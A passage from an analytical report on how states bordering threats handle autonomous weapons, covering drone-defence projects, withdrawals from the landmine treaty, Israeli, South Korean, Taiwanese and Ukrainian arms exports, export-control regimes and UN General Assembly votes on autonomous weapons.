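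The European Union's drone defence project is further behind. The European Commission had hoped for a first working capacity by the end of 2026, but in June the eastern states were still asking it to activate the scheme, according to Libertad Digital's *Los países del flanco Este de la UE piden activar la iniciativa* (2026). In September EU governments chose drones and an "Eastern Flank Watch" as two of five joint defence projects. Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026) reports that a total of €325 million is available for projects of up to €80 billion each. That would cover about 0.4 per cent of one project of that size. A leaked report found that only a third of EU counter-drone programmes would deliver by 2030, according to Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026).

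| Project | Automatic steps | What people decide | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Shield and Baltic barriers | None | Where to build, when to block roads, whether to attack | Partly built |
| Finland's fence | Cameras and sensors raise an alarm | How guards respond | Due for completion in 2026 |
| Merops | Detection and classification; the decision to attack can be automatic | The mode; crews' practice not public | In use |
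| SAN | Detection and tracking | Firing authority not public | First three platoons due by year end |
| NATO's zone | Detection and data sharing; firing if national rules allow | Each state's rules on firing | Trials |
| EU drone defence | Detection and data sharing, as planned | National forces would decide to fire | Planning and first funding |

### Leaving the landmine treaty

Anti-personnel mines already attack without anyone's approval, a step planners still debate for the zone. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans mines that a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact. It permits anti-tank mines, as well as explosives similar to the banned ones if a soldier watches and sets them off. In the language of autonomous weapons, the treaty requires a human in the loop for mines that attack people but not for those that attack vehicles.

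On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their troops needed flexibility and freedom of choice. Finland announced its own plan to leave two weeks later. Its army had pointed to Russia's use of massed infantry in Ukraine, and Finland has a very long border to defend. The treaty lets a state leave six months after it notifies the UN.

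| State | Parliament voted | UN notified | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The votes were lopsided: 157 to 18 in Finland and 413 to 15 in Poland's lower house.

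The Russian threat clearly mattered, since no NATO member further west has left the landmine ban. But the ministers acted three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and only a month after the US vice-president, JD Vance, announced in Munich that US assistance to Europe would shrink. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *East Shield* (2026) begins its account of Polish policy with that speech. Doubt about US support fits the timing better than fear of Russia alone, though Ukraine had also gained more experience with mines by then.

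Solidarity played a part too. Estonia's government backed the joint recommendation although it said it had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the banned mines. Poland, Lithuania and Finland, by contrast, plan to produce them. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in February 2026 that Poland would soon be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours, which suggests that it means to store the mines until a crisis. ta3's *Na hranici s Ruskom rastie obranný val NATO* (2026) reports that Poland is preparing hundreds of thousands of mines, some of which may be anti-tank mines, which the ban never covered.

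Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Its government regretted Finland's decision and warned that weakening the ban would make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use mines again. Norway gives up less by staying because its border with Russia is short and remote, but its choice shows that bordering Russia does not by itself determine whether a state leaves.

South Korea and Israel never joined the landmine ban. Neither did the United States, Russia or China, so refusing to join does not by itself show that a government fears for its survival.

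### Ukraine could not leave, so it suspended

Ukraine joined the mine ban treaty in 2005. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, which the treaty forbade it to accept. In July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. It argued that Russia, which never joined, uses mines on a huge scale and has an unfair advantage because the treaty bars Ukraine from using them.

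Ukraine chose to suspend the landmine treaty because it could not withdraw during the war. If a state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The treaty has no clause on suspension, allows no reservations and forbids the use of mines "under any circumstances". Campaigners and several other parties to the treaty objected to the suspension on these grounds.

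The objectors to Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban have the better legal case, though Ukraine's military reasons are easy to understand. Ukraine's best argument is that the general law of treaties lets a state suspend an agreement after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. A full-scale invasion by a neighbour that had promised to respect its borders is a fundamental change, but the parties foresaw war in general and wrote the exit clause to keep the ban in force during wartime. If being invaded were enough to suspend the treaty, the treaty would stop protecting civilians in the places where armies are most likely to lay mines.

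The five NATO states avoided this restriction by withdrawing while they were at peace. The clause was meant to hold states to their commitments in wartime, but it gave governments that feared war a reason to withdraw before one began.

### Do the mines work, and whom do they hurt?

Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey, counted 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2024. About 90 per cent of those whose status was known were civilians, and nearly half of the civilians whose age was known were children. In the mid-1990s the ICRC estimated about 2,000 mine casualties a month, while the Monitor counted fewer than 3,500 in the whole of 2013. The ban and years of clearance probably account for much of that fall, although the end of several wars also helped and the two figures come from different methods.

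The governments reply that they would lay mines differently. All five remain bound by an older protocol to the CCW, the treaty behind the Geneva talks. The protocol requires armies to record minefields, and to fence and guard any minefield whose mines do not disarm themselves. No more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If an army scattered 100,000 of these mines, up to 10,000 could remain after 30 days and up to 100 could still work after 120 days.

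The Falkland Islands partly support this reply. Argentina mined them in 1982, the British fenced the minefields, and clearance ended in 2020 without a recorded civilian casualty. But few people live there, and there was no more fighting around the fences. Eastern Poland has farms and villages, and border guards recorded about 30,000 attempts to cross from Belarus in 2024, many of them by migrants at night. Shelling would also soon destroy a fence. Many of the casualties in Landmine Monitor's count come from improvised mines laid by armed groups, so they are a poor guide to what Finland's army would do, though they do show the danger to civilians if an army retreats and loses its maps.

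Critics who question the military value of anti-personnel mines cite a 1996 study for the ICRC that examined 26 conflicts and found none in which these mines had decided the outcome. The governments' best counter-example is Ukraine's failed counter-offensive of 2023, in which dense Russian minefields stopped armoured columns. However, anti-tank mines, which are legal, did much to stop the columns, along with artillery and helicopters. Anti-personnel mines made a real but modest contribution, mainly by making it dangerous for engineers to clear a path by hand. Drones watching the minefield can now do some of this, although they are hampered by fog and jamming, which do not affect mines.

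### What mines can teach about autonomous weapons

Mines and autonomous weapons raise the same legal difficulty, because the user must judge every possible strike in advance. This is much harder with a mine, which responds only to pressure or a tripwire and may remain active for 50 years, while a Harpy loitering munition runs out of fuel within hours. Better software might also allow an autonomous weapon to distinguish soldiers from farmers, which a pressure plate cannot do. Someone who supports the mine ban can therefore consistently accept some autonomous weapons, especially short-lived ones aimed at objects.

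Supporters of the landmine ban also had evidence that campaigners against autonomous weapons lack. By 1997 surgeons had treated mine victims for decades, and governments knew roughly how many people mines hurt and where. A comparable count for autonomous weapons could be made only after people had died, and nobody has one, partly because investigators often cannot tell from the wreckage whether a person or software chose the target.

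A ban on autonomous weapons would probably restrain a threatened state less than the mine ban did. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the mine ban treaty in 2012, so it has to manufacture new ones now that it has left. Under a treaty that only required human approval, an army could keep its drones and switch off the approval step with a software update. Inspectors would also find it much harder to confirm that the approval step had stayed on than to verify that mines had been destroyed.

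## What these states export, and to whom

Once a government exports a weapon, it has little control over how the buyer uses it. In the 1990s Israel sold China about 100 Harpys, loitering munitions that search for radars and attack them without an operator. A decade later, American officials feared that China would use the Harpys against Taiwan and US forces. The resulting dispute led Israel to pass the law under which it still licenses arms exports.

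### Harpy and the quarrel with Washington

Israel's original sale of Harpy drones to China had American approval, according to Voice of America's *US, Israel Discuss Curbs on Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005). The Forward's *China Crisis Straining U.S.-Israel Ties* dates the sale to 1999, though other accounts put it earlier in the decade. The dispute began in 2004, when some of the drones went back to Israel for what the Israelis called routine maintenance and the Americans called an upgrade. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported that US officials feared China would get new sensors able to find a radar even after its crew had switched it off, which would have removed the main defence against Harpy. A US congressional commission had already warned that Harpy threatened command facilities on Taiwan.

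In 1996 Israel agreed to fit Chinese aircraft with the Phalcon airborne radar for about $1 billion. Prime Minister Ehud Barak cancelled the deal in July 2000 after months of American threats, according to the Middle East Forum's *At What Cost Israel-China Ties*.

In April 2005, the Pentagon suspended some information-sharing on the F-35 fighter jet and threatened to drop Israel from the programme over its Harpy drone deal with China. AFP (2005), citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reported that Washington had demanded details of more than 60 Israeli deals with China and that the Pentagon was not answering the Israeli defence ministry's calls. Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005) reported that by May, Israel had agreed not to upgrade the drones and expected to have to compensate China.

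In August the United States and Israel agreed to consult each other on future Israeli weapons sales. A Pentagon spokesman said this did not give the United States a veto, according to the United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales*. Washington had no formal veto, but it hardly needed one because Israel depended on billions of dollars in American military aid and wanted the F-35.

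Israel set up an export control agency in 2006 and passed the Defence Export Control Law in 2007. A company needs one licence to market a weapon abroad and another to export it, and breaking the rules is a crime. The defence ministry consults the foreign ministry and weighs security, foreign relations and Israel's international obligations. The law does not require the defence ministry to refuse a buyer because of the buyer's human rights record.

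Israel's dependence on the United States explains this episode better than any threat to Israel does. Israel faced much the same enemies in 2005 as when it sold the drones, but the United States had hardened its attitude to Chinese weapons. The agreement also came too late to undo the sale. In 2017 China paraded the ASN-301, a munition that looks very like Harpy. Taiwan has its own radar-hunting drone, so China and Taiwan now both have this kind of autonomous weapon.

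### Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh and Pakistan

Azerbaijan bought the Harop, a successor to the Harpy that adds a camera and a human operator, while preparing to retake Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenian forces had held this mostly Armenian region, which lies inside Azerbaijan's borders, since the 1990s. In April 2016 a Harop reportedly hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers to the front and killed seven people. Azerbaijan used many more Harops in autumn 2020, during a 44-day war in which it won back much of the lost territory.

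Azerbaijan published video from Harops as they dived on air-defence vehicles, artillery and trenches. Armenia's losses included parts of its S-300 missile batteries, which were among its most valuable equipment. It is harder to establish how much of the damage Harops did, because the munition destroys its camera on impact and the footage stops just before the explosion. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a reusable drone that Azerbaijan flew in the same war, drops small bombs and can stay overhead to film the wreckage, so most of the videos that clearly show results are from TB2s. The Harop footage also does not show that a machine chose any of the targets.

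A sale to Azerbaijan also tested Israel's export law. In 2017 the Israeli press reported that staff of Aeronautics, an Israeli drone company, had attacked an Armenian position with a loitering munition to demonstrate it to Azerbaijani buyers. The company denied it. The defence ministry suspended the company's licence for the sale but later restored it, and prosecutors eventually brought charges. Although the law allowed Israel to punish a company's conduct, it did not stop Israeli weapons from reaching Azerbaijan before or during the 2020 war.

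India began buying Harops around 2009. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India attacked sites in Pakistan. On 8 May it said it had struck Pakistani air-defence radars and disabled an air-defence system at Lahore. Pakistan said it had brought down 25 Harops. It also said that another drone had damaged a military site near Lahore and wounded four soldiers, and that a civilian had died in Sindh province.

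Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, but their accounts are partly compatible. If India launched 26 Harops and one got through, India could claim a hit at Lahore and Pakistan could claim to have shot down 25. One hit from 26 drones would be a poor result, unless India sent some of them to make Pakistani crews switch on their radars and reveal their positions. Attacking a nuclear-armed neighbour's radars is risky, because its commanders may think a larger attack is about to follow.

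### Israel's record sales

Israel signed export contracts worth $5.8 billion in 2015 and $19.2 billion in 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026). The ministry says exports "quadrupled" over the decade, but by its own figures they grew 3.3-fold. Companies report these contracts when they sign them, so some of the weapons will not arrive for years.

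Missiles, rockets and air defence made up 29 per cent of Israel's defence exports in 2025, and drones only 4 per cent, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). In 2022, drones had accounted for about a quarter, according to the ministry's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023). The value of drone exports fell from about $3.1 billion to $0.8 billion over those three years. The ministry doesn't publish a separate figure for loitering munitions, so they could be in either category.

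The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute measures deliveries of major arms by military value instead of price. Its *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) ranks Israel seventh among exporters for 2021–25, with 4.4 per cent of the world total. India took 29 per cent of Israel's exports and Germany 21 per cent. Germany's largest purchase was Arrow 3, which intercepts ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. The United States had to approve that sale because it had helped to develop the system. At the end of 2025, foreign customers had at least 78 Israeli surface-to-air missile systems on order or preselected, more than for any other of the ten largest suppliers. Israel's main automated weapons exports are therefore probably defences against missiles and aircraft, where automation is easiest to justify.

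George and colleagues note that the war in Gaza has made some governments more reluctant to buy from Israel. In *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row*, Fabian (2026) reports the ministry's view that European demand is still high. But Europe's share of new contracts fell from 54 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025, and the value of its contracts fell from about $8 billion to $6.9 billion. A few large deals can change these figures a lot, so the fall may have little to do with Gaza. Sales to Asia and the Pacific nearly doubled, which more than offset the drop in Europe.

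The government is also making exports easier. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel targets $20 billion in defense exports by next year* reports that by late November 2026 the ministry had handled about 16,000 applications for marketing licences and 5,900 for new export licences that year. The agency created after the Harpy dispute has cut dozens of days from its processing times. Neither figure for applications separates approvals from refusals.

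### South Korea and NATO's eastern members

South Korea supplied 3 per cent of the world's major arms exports in 2021–25, and 58 per cent of those went to Poland. The official value of its contracts rose to about $17 billion in 2022, when Poland placed its first big orders, and had fallen below $10 billion by 2024. Most of the equipment is crewed. At the end of 2025, foreign customers had outstanding orders or preselections for 820 South Korean tanks, at least 1,114 artillery pieces and 88 combat aircraft.

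Air defence systems are the closest thing to autonomous weapons in these sales. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Iraq have ordered Cheongung-II, a missile battery that intercepts aircraft and ballistic missiles. South Korea has also sold the Super aEgis II sentry gun to the Gulf, with the firing safeguards customers demanded, but the gun makes up a tiny part of its arms exports.

SIPRI calculates that two of the threatened states, South Korea and Israel, were the second- and third-largest arms suppliers to European NATO members in 2021–25, behind the United States. South Korea provided 8.6 per cent of these members' arms imports and Israel 7.7 per cent.

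Poland accounted for 1 per cent of world arms exports, and 94 per cent of its exports went to Ukraine, much of them as aid. Poland also sells Warmate, a loitering munition controlled by a human operator, and South Korea ordered about 200 of them in 2024. Milrem, Estonia's best-known military robot company, sells unmanned ground vehicles to several NATO armies. In 2023 EDGE, a state-owned arms group from the United Arab Emirates, bought a majority stake in Milrem. A small country can therefore lose ownership of an arms company, as well as control of the weapons it exports.

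### Taiwan's new market in Europe

Taiwan's drone exports rose from NT$140 million in 2024 to NT$2.9 billion (about US$90 million) in 2025 (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan drone sector expands Japanese tie-ups*). Their share of the industry's output rose from about 3 per cent to 22 per cent. Poland and the Czech Republic have been the main buyers, and many of the drones probably go on to Ukraine. Taiwanese suppliers are seeking closer ties with Ukraine's drone makers (Liao 2026, *Taiwan drone suppliers push into Western defense chains as Ukraine demand climbs*).

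These sales have kept factories busy while Taiwan's parties argued over the army's own drones, but they may not last. Taipei Times' *As drone exports surge, stable foreign demand remains elusive* (2026) covers a report that found no steady demand from foreign governments and continued dependence on China for key materials. An industry that supplies mainly one war could lose most of its customers when that war ends. The trade figures also do not separate armed drones from unarmed ones, or autonomous drones from piloted ones.

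### Ukraine opens the door slowly

Ukraine stopped almost all arms exports after Russia's invasion without passing a legal ban. Matviienko (2026), in *The Red Tape of Ukraine’s Semi-Open Arms Exports*, explains that the commission responsible for approving sales either did not meet or rejected every application. Opponents of exports argued that selling weapons abroad would leave fewer for soldiers at the front, and that donors might wonder why a country selling weapons needed aid.

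Manufacturers replied that the state could not afford everything they could make. Defence ministry figures cited in *Exports under special supervision* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, support this claim. The industry could produce about $50 billion worth of weapons in 2026, but the state planned to buy no more than $13 billion worth.

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced controlled exports in September 2025 and said the income would pay for more drones at the front. The export commission resumed work in February 2026 and approved most of its first 40 applications, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's 2026 defence exports could hit several billion dollars* (2026). By 10 October it had dealt with more than 400 applications and approved over 90 per cent, Ukrinform reports, but only 18 companies had permission to sell finished weapons. Most of the approvals were probably for parts,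 services and joint production. The Ukrainian site vlasti.net reported in July that the first permit for finished attack drones covered F10s for the US armed forces, under a contract for 2,000.

On 1 July the government introduced a fast track that cuts the review from 90 days to 30 for countries that have signed a "Drone Deal", a defence cooperation agreement with Kyiv. Sales of "critical" goods and applications that raise objections during the review still have to go through the commission, according to the security council (RNBO) announcement, *В Україні запроваджено Fast Track для експорту окремих категорій військової продукції*. In mid-September officials had still not finished the lists of critical goods and eligible countries, according to Laichter (2026), in *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*. LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026)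 reports that the fast track had produced no permits three months after it was introduced.

The government also charges exporters 20 per cent on finished products and 30 per cent on components. The charge on components could make some of them unprofitable to export. In Laichter's example, a Ukrainian sensor costs $120 to make and competes with a Chinese one that sells for $150. A Ukrainian company that matched the Chinese price would keep $105 after the charge and lose $15 on each sale.

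Finished drones allow a much larger markup. A Ukrainian unit bought small attack drones for about $513 each in June 2026, while the Pentagon set a price of $4,500 for drones with similar specifications. If a Ukrainian company received the full American price, the 20 per cent charge would be $900, enough for the government to buy another drone for its own troops with $387 left over. Exports could therefore increase the army's supply of drones, provided factories have spare capacity.

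### What export controls say about autonomy

Each of these governments licenses its own arms exports. Some also belong to international agreements that guide or limit their decisions. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree to control exports of listed weapons and sensitive technology, but each member decides for itself whether to approve a sale. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) have agreed to refuse almost all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Harpy and Harop can fly that far but carry much smaller warheads, so an MTCR member would consider such a sale case by case.

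Only the Arms Trade Treaty is legally binding. It forbids a sale if the exporting government knows that the buyer will use the weapons for genocide or attacks on civilians. It also requires the government to refuse a sale if there is an overriding risk of serious violations of international humanitarian law. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states must also apply the European Union's common criteria for arms exports.

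| State | Share of major arms exports, 2021–25 | Largest buyer | Wassenaar | MTCR | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 4.4% | India (29%) | No, but follows its lists | No, but follows its rules | Signed, not ratified |
| South Korea | 3.0% | Poland (58%) | Member | Member | Party |
| Poland | 1.0% | Ukraine (94%) | Member | Member | Party |
| Ukraine | 0.3% | China (64%) | Member | Member | Signed, not ratified |
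| Finland | Outside the top 25 | – | Member | Member | Party |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Outside the top 25 | – | Members | Not members | Parties |
| Taiwan | Outside the top 25 | – | Excluded; applies similar lists | Excluded | Excluded |

None of these agreements makes a weapon's ability to choose its own targets a reason to refuse a sale. Where the control lists mention autonomy, the term refers to flying without a pilot. The MTCR, for example, covers some drones that navigate by themselves and can spray aerosols, because somebody could use them to spread chemical or biological weapons. Ukraine's published fast-track rules similarly do not mention human control. Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine introduces a special mechanism for arms exports* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists missile-related obligations, critical goods and objections from the security services among the reasons for extra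 review.

A licensing official could still use the Arms Trade Treaty to refuse a licence to export an autonomous weapon after concluding that the buyer would use it carelessly among civilians. But the refusal would be a judgment about that buyer, so another army could get the same weapon. Israel, which has exported autonomous weapons for longer than any other state in this report, has not ratified the treaty.

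Export controls based on lists of equipment also work better for a Harpy than for a Ukrainian guidance module. A Harpy is easy to recognise as a weapon, whereas the module's software can be sent over the internet. Officials can require a licence for that software but would struggle to notice if somebody sent it without one.

### Do threatened states have to export?

A small army buys few weapons, so development costs add a lot to the price of each one. Suppose a missile costs $600 million to develop. If the home army buys 1,000, development adds $600,000 to the price of each. If foreign customers buy another 3,000, it adds only $150,000. The United States orders enough weapons to spread such costs without exports, but Israel doesn't. Before the 2023 war, Israel exported around three-quarters of the arms it produced, according to common estimates. Amir Baram, the director general of Israel's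 defence ministry, says the budget for building up the army relies heavily on these sales. He has an interest in saying so, but George and colleagues also conclude that export growth helped strengthen the industry that supports Israel's wars.

Ukraine is a partial counterexample, because it built one of the world's largest drone industries with almost no exports. Its own army bought the drones, and allies helped to pay. Keeping that industry may be harder than building it was. In an October 2025 survey by an industry association that lobbies for exports, 51 per cent of manufacturers were considering moving production abroad, most often to Poland. More of these companies cited security (89 per cent) than export restrictions (61 per cent) as a reason, and permission to export would not protect their factories from Russian missiles.

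A state that needs foreign customers also doesn't have to sell to any particular one. Israel gave up the Chinese market in 2005, and its industry did not collapse. The industry's annual contracts have more than tripled since 2015. It could presumably have survived without Azerbaijan as well. Azerbaijan also supplies much of Israel's oil and borders Iran, but these benefits are far from necessary for Israel's existence.

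A government that feared for the state's survival would probably keep scarce weapons at home, as Ukraine did for about four years. Israel signed record export contracts in 2025, and by March 2026 it was reportedly rationing its own Arrow interceptors. Germany had put its first Arrow battery into service in December 2025. The Israeli government could argue that foreign orders pay for production lines it needs in an emergency, and it isn't public whether Germany received any interceptors that Israel could have used. South Korea reportedly diverted to Poland some tanks and howitzers intended for the South Korean army, which suggests that South Korea did not expect to need them soon.

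The strongest evidence for the idea that these states use survival as a cover for commerce is their arms sales to rivals of their own partners. China, which is Russia's most important economic partner and threatens Taiwan, received 64 per cent of Ukraine's major arms exports in 2021–25. The period includes the year before the full-scale invasion, and Ukraine's exports fell by two-thirds from the previous five years, so much of this trade probably came from older contracts.

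Israel also sold reconnaissance drones to Russia from 2009 and licensed a Russian company to build more. Russia later flew them over Ukraine and developed an armed version. Israeli officials reportedly hoped the sale would also help persuade Moscow not to sell Iran S-300 air defences that would have made an attack on its nuclear sites more dangerous. Russia suspended the S-300 sale in 2010 but delivered the missiles in 2016.

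## How these states vote and negotiate on autonomous weapons

Export licences don't limit how autonomous a weapon may be, so a rule binding several of these states would have to come from a new treaty. Israel argues that none is needed. South Korea, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states say that any negotiations must take place in Geneva, where a single government can block the result. Ukraine, the only one of these states fighting off an invasion, has said very little about a treaty.

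### Israel's case that existing law is enough

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on autonomous weapons, and governments sent him their views. In its 2024 submission, Israel mainly argued that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons and provides "a sufficient legal framework" for any future use of them in war.

The claim depends on a distinction between the "primary rules" of IHL and ideas that help people apply them. Primary rules set out what an army must or must not do, such as sparing civilians or never using a banned weapon. In Israel's view, control, predictability and reliability are not primary rules, so an officer breaks the law by bombing a crowded market but not merely by having little control over the weapon. Israel concludes that international law does not require human control, which is "not an end in and of itself",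 though it is one of the things that may help an army follow the law in some circumstances.

Israel also objects to judging a weapon only by its capabilities, without considering where an army intends to use it and what role people play in its use. The objection has some force, because the danger Harpy poses to bystanders depends on where it is used. It could kill bystanders if launched over a suburb, but it endangers almost nobody outside the target ship when launched over open sea at a warship's radar, whether or not an operator is watching. Israel's reasoning implies that existing law already covers a launch over a suburb, because a commander who launched there without checking would have failed to take precautions.

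Israel wants the talks to cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons and to stay within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It credits the CCW's experts with balancing military necessity against humanitarian concerns, and warns that rival forums would duplicate the work and split opinion.

Israel does not mention its enemies or its survival anywhere in the paper, although it was at war in Gaza when it submitted the text. Any government that wanted to avoid new restrictions could make the same argument, and some of Israel's adversaries use parts of it. Iran and Israel had been at war in June 2025. That autumn, Iran's delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the CCW was the best place for the talks, which should stay limited to lethal autonomous weapons, according to UN Transcripts, a machine-made record of UN meetings. Russia's delegate told the same meeting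 that existing law needed no updating and that autonomous weapons could make mistakes less likely.

Israel has a simpler reason to prefer the CCW. The CCW decides by consensus, so Israel can veto proposals there, while it often loses General Assembly votes by very large margins. On 1 December 2025, for example, the Assembly voted 145 to 6 for a text on the importance of Israel joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A government with that record would want a consensus forum for almost any subject. Human Rights Watch (2024) names Israel, India, Russia and the United States as the main states that have repeatedly blocked CCW proposals to negotiate a binding treaty.

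### Can an army obey the law without controlling the weapon?

Supporters of a treaty can accept Israel's narrow point that existing law has no separate rule on human control. Their best reply is that the law places its duties on people. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for instance, requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Israel has not joined that protocol, but it accepts that armies must take precautions. An officer who can't predict which of 40 vehicles in a valley a weapon will strike can't weigh the expected harm to civilians. By this reasoning, which is essentially the ICRC's, armies need some degree of control over a weapon to obey rules that Israel already accepts.

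Israel could answer that such an officer would be breaking the existing rules, so no new one is needed. That answer is reasonable for extreme cases but much weaker for ordinary ones, because general duties leave each army to decide how long a weapon may search and over how large an area. One army might allow eight hours near a town, while another might allow only one. A treaty could set the limit in advance so that soldiers could train to it, whereas a court could settle the question only after a strike, if it ever heard the case.

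States have added specific rules to general ones before. In 1995 they could have relied on the old ban on causing unnecessary suffering to deal with blinding lasers, but they adopted a CCW protocol that bans the use of lasers designed to blind people, wherever an army might use them. Israel joined this protocol, which bans a weapon because of its design, regardless of context. Israel calls that approach problematic for autonomous weapons.

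The ICRC also wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for one in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Just before the November conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

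Israel's point about context is strongest against a ban on all autonomous weapons, which few governments are seeking. According to Human Rights Watch, most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit weapons that by their nature work without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. They would allow other autonomous weapons under rules that keep people in meaningful control.

Such a treaty would probably let Israel keep Iron Dome, which attacks rockets, and Harpy, though perhaps with limits on Harpy's search area and flight time. South Korean companies could no longer offer a sentry gun that shoots people automatically, but South Korea's army does not seem to use one. Ukraine could use terminal guidance as long as a pilot picks the target, but it could not use a drone that searches for infantry by itself. If Taiwan could join, its drones could still hunt ships because ships are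 objects, although the crews aboard would make ships a harder case than rockets.

The treaty would therefore take away little that these armies are known to use now. It would mainly limit their freedom to use weapons with more autonomy later, which a government that expects a war may value highly. These governments might also worry that a future meeting could interpret the word "meaningful" more strictly than the signatories did.

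### The General Assembly votes

The General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on non-binding, Austrian-led resolutions about autonomous weapons. Members vote first in the disarmament committee and then, usually in December, in the full Assembly. A few states change their vote between the two or miss one of them.

In 2023, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). Computer Weekly names the states that opposed it or abstained. The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. For 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a count of 163, which appears to be the committee result.

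| Vote | For–against–abstaining | Israel | Ukraine | Poland | Baltic states | South Korea and Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, committee | 164–5–8 | Abstained | For or absent | For or absent | For or absent | For or absent |
| December 2024, full Assembly | 166–3–15 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | For or absent |
| December 2025, full Assembly | 164–6–7 | Against | Did not vote | Abstained | For | For |
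| 2026, committee | 163 for | – | – | – | – | – |

The six votes against in 2025 came from Israel, the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Burundi.

### Why the Baltic states abstained in 2024 but not in 2025

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and voted for the 2025 one. The danger from Russia had not eased by then, so that danger alone can't explain the change. The resolutions also differed. The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, outside the CCW. The 2025 resolution put more weight on the CCW talks in Geneva, calling on the CCW's members to finish the draft elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

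A joint statement supports this explanation. Britain's delegate delivered it before the committee voted in 2025, on behalf of 15 governments, including South Korea, Poland, Finland and all three Baltic states. According to UN Transcripts, they held that any negotiations had to happen inside the CCW and that nobody should decide beforehand what kind of agreement would result. They praised the experts' progress and hoped for agreement in 2026. The statement doesn't mention Russia, North Korea or any special need of threatened states, and Canada and Australia signed it too.

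The threat helps explain who abstained in 2024. Ukraine abstained, and so did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. Turkey was the only other NATO member to abstain. Britain and Canada did not abstain, though they joined the statement about the CCW a year later. Governments close to the war in Ukraine seem to have been readier to act on an objection that safer governments shared. But Finland, which has a long border with Russia, did not abstain.

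Poland's vote is harder to explain, because it abstained again in 2025 after signing the same statement as the Baltic states. It gave the committee no separate explanation, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Poland has a larger arms industry than its Baltic neighbours and makes its own loitering munitions, so one guess is that it has more to lose from new rules. Another guess is that it wanted to avoid opposing Washington directly.

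### Did these states follow Washington?

The United States did not vote against the resolution or abstain in the committee in 2023 or in the full Assembly in 2024. It voted against it in 2025, under a new administration. If dependence on the United States determined how the other governments voted, they should also have moved toward opposition that year.

Only Israel followed the United States, moving from abstention to opposition. The Baltic states, which could hardly defend themselves for long without American help, moved the other way. South Korea, which hosts about 28,500 American troops, voted in favour. Dependence on an ally therefore explains little about most of these votes, even if it strongly influences what the same governments buy.

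Even Israel's timing may have another explanation, because the 2025 text mentioned future negotiations. In votes on individual paragraphs, the one mentioning negotiations received 138 votes in favour, the fewest of any, while the most popular received 150, according to Reaching Critical Will. Israel might have opposed that wording whatever the United States did.

Israel's vote on a separate resolution the same day makes American influence look more likely. Israel joined the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi in opposing a resolution on military AI that scheduled informal discussions and did not commit anyone to a treaty. Israel's stated objections to a new law on autonomous weapons hardly apply to that resolution.

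### Why Ukraine may prefer not to vote

Ukraine did not vote on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, even to abstain. Its delegates took part in other votes that morning, abstaining on one resolution about outer space and opposing another, according to UN records. Ukraine therefore probably chose not to vote, though a delegate may have failed to press the button. It also did not sign the statement by the 15 governments or explain its position to the committee.

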